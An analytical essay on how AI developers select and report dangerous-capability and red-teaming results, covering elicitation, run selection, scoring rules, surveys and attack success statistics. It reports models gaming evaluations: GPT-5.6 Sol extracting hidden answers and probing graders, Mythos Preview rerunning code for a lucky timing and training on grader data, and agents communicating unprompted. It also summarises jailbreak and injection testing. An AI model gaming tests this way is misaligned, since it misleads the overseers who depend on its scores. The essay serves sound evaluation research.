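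Fine-tuning a model to be harmful is a stronger form of elicitation. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version didn't reach the High capability threshold.

On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI also used a method from dangerous-capability tests for some of the scores it advertised, testing Astra's hacking ability without the safeguards used in production. For one reverse-engineering test, OpenAI's results table lists the 88.0% of tasks that Astra solved on a single attempt rather than the 99.2% it solved within four attempts.

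The o3 card listed custom post-training, scaffolding and prompting among the elicitation methods OpenAI had tried, but the corresponding sentence in the GPT-5.5 card lists only scaffolding and prompting. OpenAI may have shortened the sentence without changing its practice, since outside institutes did receive a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. Readers can't tell from the sentence whether the in-house biological tests used a helpful-only GPT-5.5.

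### Reading a score without its settings

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is informative even when the test settings aren't disclosed, because the model did at least that well. A low score is much less informative without the settings, because the reader can't tell whether the model has little of the capability or the testers used too weak a configuration to reveal it. OpenAI's general warning that its results are a "lower bound" is true of almost any test and doesn't help a reader judge how much more capable the model might be.

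The launch page can help with that judgement. Pro added 4 to 11 points for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the benchmarks in the table where it helped. If the ordinary model scores 5 points below a threshold, Pro may reach it. Pro alone probably won't close a 30-point gap, but a better scaffold might, since changing the harness added 37 points to Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3. These are rough guides from other tests and could be wrong for a test of virology or hacking.

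Missing settings are weak evidence that a developer is hiding something. OpenAI also left token budgets off GPT-5.5's launch page, where it had nothing to gain by omitting them, so many of these omissions are probably habit. An omission is more suspicious when the developer states the setting for its launch benchmarks but not for its dangerous-capability tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's reasoning effort. Even then, the omission justifies giving less weight to a finding that the model is just below a threshold, but not assuming that the model is above it.

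Comparisons between models need more caution than single scores. If a new model scores about the same as its predecessor on a hacking test, hacking ability may have stalled, or the testers may have given the new model fewer attempts or less reasoning time. Readers can tell which only if the developer states the settings for both models.

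## Choosing among runs, metrics and settings after the tests

Once the tests finish, the developer must turn thousands of the model's answers into a few numbers. It has to decide whether to average repeated runs or take the best one, how to count refusals, whether to discard a run in which the testing software crashed, and what to do if the model cheated. For Astra's tacit-knowledge test, changing only how refusals were counted raised the score from 63% to 90%.

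Analytic flexibility is testers' freedom to choose among defensible analyses of the same evidence after seeing the results. They can use it without being dishonest. Testers look for faults when a score is unwelcome, as OpenAI's staff did with Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. High scores are the unwelcome ones on dangerous-capability tests, so the published results can be biased towards showing low risk even if every correction is right. Testers disclose selectively when they publish one analysis and omit another that indicates a greater risk.

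Psychology has already had problems with researchers choosing what to report after seeing their results. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. She thinks the risk is even greater in experiments on AI agents, because trying another configuration takes seconds, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the final paper. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to shift towards a number seen just before, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for handling outliers. Depending on which combination she reported, she could have claimed a strong human-like bias, no bias or a bias in the opposite direction.

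Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks safer, since fixed questions and standard metrics leave fewer choices. Dangerous-capability tests probably fall in between, because their questions are usually fixed but the developer often wrote them, set the pass mark and decided how to score a refusal.

### The lowest of several runs

Suppose a model would answer 55% of all possible questions on some topic correctly. The developer tests it on 100 questions drawn at random and treats 50% as the alarm threshold. The score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5 questions, so the threshold lies about one standard deviation below the true score. Using the bell curve as an approximation, a single run falls below 50% about 16% of the time. (The exact figure is 13% if a score of exactly 50 sets off the alarm and 18% if it doesn't.)

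If the developer does five runs and reports only the lowest, the alarm goes off only when all five reach the threshold. The chance that the reported score falls below it is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 58%

| Runs | Lowest run is below 50% | Average of the runs is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 20 | 97% | practically never |

More testing makes an averaged score more trustworthy but a selected score less trustworthy, and a reader who sees only one number cannot tell whether it was averaged or selected.

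The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, with a fresh sample of questions for each. Developers commonly rerun the same questions, so the scores vary less and picking the lowest makes less difference than the table suggests. Reusing questions also weakens the average as a safeguard, because five runs on a set that happens to be unusually hard will all score too low.

Choosing the highest score can also be the cautious choice. If a developer reported the highest of five runs, a model with a true score of 45% would set off a false alarm 58% of the time. Anthropic deliberately accepts this kind of error. It ran each of its tests of Claude Opus 4.6's research ability 30 times, reported the maximum for most of them, and used the best scores from any snapshot in its assessment. On a launch benchmark, the same practice would make the product look better than it is.

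One of Anthropic's tests instead uses an average. To reach the threshold, a model must solve more than half of 45 hard software problems on average across ten trials. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, just short of the required 22.5, though its best trial may well have passed. The result mattered little because Anthropic had already met the security requirements attached to that threshold.

Claude Mythos Preview gave an unintended example of choosing among runs in a session that Anthropic describes. A user asked the model to make some code faster. After finishing, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of them reruns of identical code in search of a favourable timing. By luck, one run took 7.473 microseconds, and the model recorded this as a new best, although it was only 1.4% below the stable median of about 7.58 in its own notes.

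### One virology test in two formats

The choice of metric can decide whether a new model looks more capable than the old one. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported in its o3 card that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the single-choice form, where the model picks one answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder multiple-response form, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

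Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compare the two pairs of results and suggest that the easier form may have been saturated. Single-choice scores make each model look more capable, but also make it look as if progress in virology had stopped.

There is no sign that OpenAI chose the format to hide the progress. It named the format in its card, and SecureBio published its recommendation later. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for the whole change. Reed and colleagues ask developers to flag such choices and explain what difference they might make, as OpenAI did when it changed another test, ProtocolQA, from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

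Comparisons with people have the same problem. Google gave no human scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro's biological tests, so Reed and colleagues added some to Google's chart. On the virology test, however, the experts had taken the multiple-response form and Gemini the single-choice form, as Reed and colleagues note under the chart. The multiple-response form is harder, and experts average only about 22% on it, so the comparison exaggerates the lead of a model that took the easier form.

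### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's skill at software work as a time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June 2026, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it.

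The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule. Under the most generous rule, Sol can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

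Each rule has some justification. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure is natural because the model did not do the task, but it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's programming ability, because it found the answer instead of working it out, but its ability to find hidden answers matters to anyone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts avoids scoring them either way, but assumes that the remaining attempts resemble those thrown away. Here it removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

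METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol falls short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusion as a result. If METR had published only "11.3 hours", it would have truthfully reported the result of its usual method, but readers would not have known that another rule gives a figure 24 times as large.

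How a tester scores runs with cheating matters much less when it reports the best of many runs. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview cheating on two research tasks. In one, the model moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the other it trained on the grader's test data. Anthropic discarded those runs. Scoring them as zero would have given the same maximum, provided at least one run without cheating remained.

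### Private variants on a public leaderboard

In the virology and time-horizon cases there is no evidence that anyone picked a result because it looked good. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, had a policy that allowed companies to do so. Visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names and later publish the score of just one. They sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta appeared on a separate leaderboard for images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then made one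 model public, in second place.

A variant's rating reflects both its quality and luck in the voting, so the highest of several ratings is on average higher than a single rating. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, which would predict winning about 57% of contests against a model that is actually equally good. The summary at the start of the same section of their paper gives a different figure, about 100 points from 10 variants.

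LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that such numbers come from a bell curve whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

The disagreement is mostly about how widely the variants' scores are spread. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the 50-point gain estimated by Singh and colleagues implies a standard deviation of about 27 points among variants. The highest of 50 draws is about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so LMArena's 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of only 5. Voting luck alone produces roughly that much spread after a few thousand votes, while 27 points would require real differences in quality. LMArena's estimate therefore covers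 only what a company gains from luck, while Singh and colleagues also include the gain from differences in quality.

Singh and colleagues also tried the tactic themselves, entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points from noise alone. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may be real, and LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is good. That is true if customers get the same variant, but the researchers say the leaderboard did not guarantee this.

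Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can say how much Meta gained, because the scores of the other variants remain private. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison found this disappointing because it doesn't address the main point, that a company can enter dozens of models and release whichever scores highest. LMArena then promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its September 2025 policy calls such scores preliminary until "enough" new votes arrive, and lets companies keep testing several variants and withdrawing them. New votes remove the luck from the score, but they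 don't show how many variants a company tried or how the rest performed. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three.

Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the variants appeared in public contests. A developer's virology and hacking tests have no such public record, and the developer may be tempted to report the lowest score.

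### Staff surveys as evidence about a threshold

Some thresholds have no adequate test. In early 2026 Anthropic's safety framework included a threshold for AI research, called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had met most of the pass marks on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead.

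In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether, within three months and with better scaffolding and tools, the model could more likely than not become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It says several of them had given answers that conflicted with their optimism, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reports that in every case the person had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The conclusions near the front of the card give the result as none of 16, and the original split appears about 170 pages later.

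METR reviewed the argument based on this survey, with access to the questions and to summaries of the follow-up. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. According to METR, it is more accurate to say that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report accordingly.

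METR rates the selective follow-up as a minor issue. It notes that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey, but it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone. Following up with only one group is a problem even without pressure. If five people could misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other. Anthropic does not report asking them, though eleven more messages would have settled the question.

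METR is more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have looked reassuring. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people give any percentage. It also notes that the survey's introduction described it as a main input to ruling the next safety level in or out, and that the key table asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

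Earlier surveys concentrated on heavy users of the models, but Anthropic deliberately included other staff in this one, on the reasonable ground that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them than in the earlier surveys, but readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from asking different people and how much from using a different model. Anthropic also did not set in advance how many positive answers would count against it. It expected "many" from a model at the threshold, which leaves open whether five out of 16 would have been many.

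METR nevertheless agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low. It bases this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on scaffolding. For Opus 4.6, five out of 16 people had given similar answers at first, but the number fell after Anthropic talked to them. Anthropic suspected the same would happen with Mythos Preview, but it published the answers without following up. Because nobody tested that suspicion, a reader can ignore it and take the answers at face value.

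The survey also carried less weight. The decision on Mythos Preview rested mainly on the judgement of one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who talked to staff and watched how research was going. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. It prints several examples of the model's failures, found by searching internal reports of problems. Examples chosen this way show how the model fails, but not how often it succeeds.

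Anthropic also surveyed its staff about their productivity with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complains that the public knows almost nothing about how the company ran the survey, including what question it asked.

### Thresholds and tests that change between cards

By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also reworded the research threshold. A model now reaches it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A model that replaced every entry-level researcher but no senior one would have met the old wording and might not meet the new one. The new wording is broader in another respect, because it also covers AI that speeds up research enormously while people still set its direction. METR thinks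 the argument about Opus 4.6 had missed this possibility.

Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward the threshold. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview's abilities had risen faster than the earlier trend, but attributed the extra gain to factors other than AI and concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic can measure faster progress, but its decision depended on its interpretation of the cause.

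A developer can also change a numerical threshold. In one biological trial, people with doctorates use the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count how many of 18 possible critical failures the protocol contains. Anthropic had previously registered an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of growing ability. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it considered this closer to the obstacles people would face in a real laboratory. The change made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Two months later, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is below the old threshold but well above the new one.

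Anthropic announced the change before it had a result that depended on it, and its reason is plausible. Keeping the old threshold would probably not have changed Mythos Preview's classification, since Anthropic now treats the trial as evidence about known weapons rather than novel ones. But a reader of the Mythos Preview section on this trial sees 4.3 compared with a benchmark of 1.8, and has to remember the earlier card to notice that the model had passed a threshold Anthropic once considered important.

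Anthropic also dropped six short computational biology tasks from the Mythos Preview card, citing new concerns about how they were specified and scored. Opus 4.6 had been the first model to cross the lower-bound threshold on all six. Anthropic says tests like these had played only a very limited part in earlier decisions, and the faults may well be real. Still, this sequence is what one would expect if testers examine alarming results more closely than reassuring ones. Publishing the new model's score with a warning about the faults would have let readers judge for themselves.

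### Partial remedies

Confidence intervals are the simplest protection, but developers use them inconsistently. Reed and colleagues compared three 2025 reports and found labelled intervals for the virology test in Google's, but not in OpenAI's or Anthropic's. An interval shows how far luck might have moved a score, but only for the analysis the developer chose. For example, METR's interval for its standard rule, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. An interval also doesn't account for unreported runs. The upper end of a 95% interval normally falls below the true score 2.5% of the time, but if a developer reports only the lowest of five independent runs, this happens about 12% of the time (1 − 0.975⁵).

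Printing every run deals with that problem. Anthropic does this in part for one biological design test, where it plots the model's eight attempts, leaving out any that fell below the median human score. But readers can't tell from a full set of runs that the metric is wrong. If OpenAI had printed every run of o3 and o1 on the single-choice version of the virology test, the two models would still have looked equal.

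Results under alternative settings or scoring rules would have exposed the difference. METR's three time horizons are the best example, and McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for such results in their reporting standard. Anthropic reported one for a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code. In its updated figures, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, just short of the threshold for eight hours of expert work, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well past the threshold for 40 hours. However, the developer also chooses which alternatives to show. Vaccaro warns that a finding that holds "across three models" can sound robust even when the researcher picked those three from a much larger set of analyses that mostly disagree.

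Several analysts working separately can catch choices that one person makes without noticing. In the comparison of the 2025 reports, two of the three analysts usually scored each test independently. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their conclusions to the companies for comment. Analysts who share an employer or rely on the same incomplete data can still make the same mistake. Anthropic has an internal team that critiques its capability reports, but the objection to counting an employee who had not answered the question came from METR, an outside reviewer. METR could raise it only because Anthropic had described the follow-up conversations to it. Anthropic also kept a general right to veto METR's review, which it did not use.

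Fixing the analysis before the results arrive removes much of a developer's freedom to choose among runs, metrics and settings. However, a developer can still change a threshold after registering it, as Anthropic did with its virology threshold.

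## Red-team findings summarised without numbers

Readers can question a published score by asking which runs and scoring rules produced it, but system cards often summarise red-teaming in a sentence or two without figures. This may be selective disclosure if the developer counted the attacks and successes and left the figures out. If nobody counted them, the problem is weak testing.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, rate red-team summaries among the most consequential claims about AI and the hardest to reproduce. They argue that developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for their threshold when they report that outside testers found a model gave no serious help with weapons. Theirs is a position paper, but a small preliminary review supports their view. Kaur (2026), in *What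 AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and 2025, and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials.

### Effort, outcome and verdict

Sentences about red-teaming in recent cards report the testers' effort, the outcome of their attacks, or only the developer's verdict.

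Effort is the easiest part of red-teaming to report. In the Astra card, OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming used 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computation on a specialised chip). Google wrote in June 2025 that outside groups had spent several weeks with Gemini 2.5. According to press accounts of OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, 16 researchers with doctorates had 40 hours to test it. Such figures suggest that a company took the testing seriously, but they don't show how well the model resisted attack. They are also hard to compare between cards, since OpenAI notes that its attacking programs have become more efficient, so the same number of GPU-hours now covers more testing.

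The Astra card gives a good example of reporting outcomes. The firm Gray Swan tested the model with 1,810 attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts. According to the accounts of the ChatGPT agent card, testers submitted 110 attacks, and 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Dividing 16 by 110 would not give a success rate if the testers submitted only their most promising attacks.

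Other sentences give only a conclusion. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra resists jailbreaks better than earlier models, citing offline tests and a program of "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* has a similar sentence, but it appears near results from a set of cyber jailbreak tests, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

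The Future of Life Institute found that Google had experts qualitatively assess Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Meta disclosed even less about Llama 4. It mentioned expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people plan biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, but gave no method, scope or risk classification.

The Astra card contains all three kinds of sentence, so one cannot simply sort companies into those that report numbers and those that don't. OpenAI gave a denominator for Gray Swan's attacks but not for the work of four other outside organisations, which bears on its decision to release the model.

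### What a reader needs to know about the testing

OpenAI's account of how those four organisations searched for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards is better than a bare verdict, but it leaves out much of what a reader needs:

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reports about the four organisations |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | No figure |
| Successes | None that met the severity criteria; no figure for lesser ones |
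| Testers' skill | Experience of red-teaming earlier OpenAI models; no number of people |
| Access | A testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards blocked a request |
| Time | No figure |
| What OpenAI fixed | A process for fixing weaknesses quickly, but no list of fixes |
| What remained | No statement |

The meaning of "none" depends on the severity criteria. OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much it weakens the model. For cyber jailbreaks, it uses the hacking benchmark ExploitBench to measure how much ability the model loses. A jailbreak that produces one dangerous answer, or that leaves the model much worse at hacking, might not meet the criteria. The testers may therefore have found no jailbreaks or a dozen minor ones.

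The meaning of a clean result also depends on how much access the testers had. The four organisations could see more than an ordinary attacker, which makes their failure to find anything serious more reassuring. OpenAI's own red-teamers could see even more, including the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, and they found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits. OpenAI says it introduced mitigations and is still testing them, but it doesn't report how many jailbreaks were found or the success rate after the fixes. The outside teams may have found nothing serious because the fixes worked, because they had less access, or because the jailbreaks they found did not meet the criteria.

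### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

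*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983, and Kaur applies it to AI. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. At that rate, a million similar attempts by users would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. The true number could be zero, but the test cannot rule out thousands. To bring the bound down to ten per million, testers would need about 300,000 attempts with no harmful answers.

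Even this bound is too low, because benchmark prompts are often variations on a few ideas. If they come in families of 25 and the answers within a family are slightly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 150 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2%. It also applies only to attempts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were much more like one another than like the queries. Most users are not attackers, however, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

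The number of hours spent testing is not enough to calculate a bound, because the formula requires the number of attempts. In 40 hours an expert might send 50 carefully built requests or 5,000 quick ones. Counting messages would not help either, since each one usually builds on the reply to the last. Kaur treats a hundred such messages as one trial, because they are not independent, and counts a second only when someone starts again from scratch.

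On that basis, a small number of campaigns gives only a very loose bound. If each of the four organisations that tested Astra ran one independent campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 1 − ⁴√0.05, or about 53%. A fifth team might therefore have had a better than even chance of finding a serious jailbreak. Each organisation may have run many campaigns, which would lower the bound, but readers can't calculate it without knowing how many.

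Astra never took the illegitimate shortcut in the honeypot test, but OpenAI's description of the test does not give the number of runs. OpenAI also warns that a rate of zero does not establish that the model would respect limits elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's count of two attacks in 500 runs is more useful because readers can calculate a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 1.4% for the attack rate.

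### Common harms and rare harms

The upper bound shows what a clean result leaves possible. Kaur also works out how far the result should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader thinks a model produces harmful answers either at some rate *p* or at half that rate, and considers the two equally likely. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

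Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the reader's starting odds by Λ gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 means that the result should barely change the reader's view. For 520 clean attempts, the figures are:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Belief in the higher rate, starting from 50% | Clean attempts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
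| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 460,514 |

A test of ordinary size can nearly settle whether a model has a fault that appears once in a hundred attempts. But a model that gives serious help with a weapon once in 100,000 attempts will almost certainly pass the same test, so a pass should not change the reader's opinion about help that rare. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that a result can prove within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She does not claim that help with biological weapons is this rare, because nobody has measured the rate well.

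A few harmful answers are also hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If a reader is trying to tell whether a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time or half as often, the higher rate would produce about five in 520 attempts, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, finding one in 520 attempts almost doubles the odds of the higher rate, while finding none reduces them by less than 3%. A card that says testers found "isolated" problems could therefore be good news or bad news.

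Skilled red-teaming that fails to break a model can still be good evidence of safety, if it would break most unsafe models and few acceptable ones. Kaur gives the illustrative case of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about as much as they would after 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a higher rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would break 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

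A developer can estimate the first of those rates by running the campaign on a model known to have the weakness, as a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories often build suitable models but almost never report how well their testers do against them. Gray Swan's comparison comes close to a positive control for Astra. The same attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time within 15 attempts, so readers at least know that they can work on a recent model.

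### Why attack success rates can mislead

A published success rate can still mislead readers if they compare it with a rate measured over a different number of attempts. Suppose each attempt on a model has an independent 0.6% chance of success. The success rate is 0.6% for one attempt, about 9% for 15 attempts and about 70% for 200. A company that reports the 200-attempt figure would look far more careless than a competitor that reports the single-attempt figure for an equally robust model. The gap can be even wider in real campaigns, because attackers learn from earlier attempts.

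Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found an invalid comparison in published research on jailbreaks. One study reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, while an established method succeeded on 31%. The new method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the established method generated only one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time, so the comparison did not establish which method was better.

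They then sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with its randomness setting raised. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

Test sets can also include requests that don't clearly violate any policy. One included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly violates any company's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation of OpenAI's policy among its ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

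The judge that decides whether an answer is harmful, often another AI model, can favour one model over another. If a model's true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × *α* + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much worse only because the judge makes different errors on its answers. Similarly, two judges often mistook the distinctive way Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answered safely for harm.

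These problems are relevant to OpenAI's comparison of 91.5% with 59%. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that the attackers who produced its fixed set of jailbreak prompts were instructed to break earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to score worse. If the advertised figures come from that set or one like it, part of the gap exists because the attackers targeted the earlier models. OpenAI partly corrects for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. The improvement may well be real, but the gap could overstate it.

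A system card can give exact counts and still omit the figure that matters, as the 2023 Claude 2 card did. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, and Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from these numbers. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users would want to know that rate because it measures how often a response is harmful.

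These are reasons to publish a success rate with the number of attempts, the requests and the judge's error rates. They don't justify replacing the rate with an adjective such as "more robust", which is also a comparison and depends on the same choices.

### What prose can do better

Red-teaming that looks for unforeseen failures should not produce a failure rate, because testers can measure a rate only if they decide in advance what counts as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this work as an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. A reproducible example of a model designing a pathogen would prove that it can, even if many earlier attempts had failed.

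The prose in the Astra card describes a result that the score alone would not show. SecureBio tested whether Astra could help someone evade screening. The version without refusals scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. But Astra also produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for both its strategy and its success in evading screening. Expert reviewers raised doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so they could not say whether it would work in practice.

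In internal testing, OpenAI noticed that agents working for the same user sometimes communicated with one another without being asked. It acknowledges that none of its published measurements capture this. Describing the behaviour in a sentence was better than leaving it out of the card until OpenAI had a metric.

Prose summaries of red-team findings need a count when they make claims about frequency, such as that a failure is rare or that a new model fails less often. Prose is enough to report that a kind of failure exists, if the description is detailed enough for readers to judge how serious the failure is.

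A good qualitative report would describe the testers' goal and experience, the tools and time they had, the model version, and the safeguards in force. For each kind of failure, it would give an example, explain the severity, and state whether the testers could reproduce it. It would also cover attacks that didn't work, what the developer changed, and whether the failures came back on retesting. The developer can leave out details that would help an attacker, such as the wording of a jailbreak, and still report all of this.

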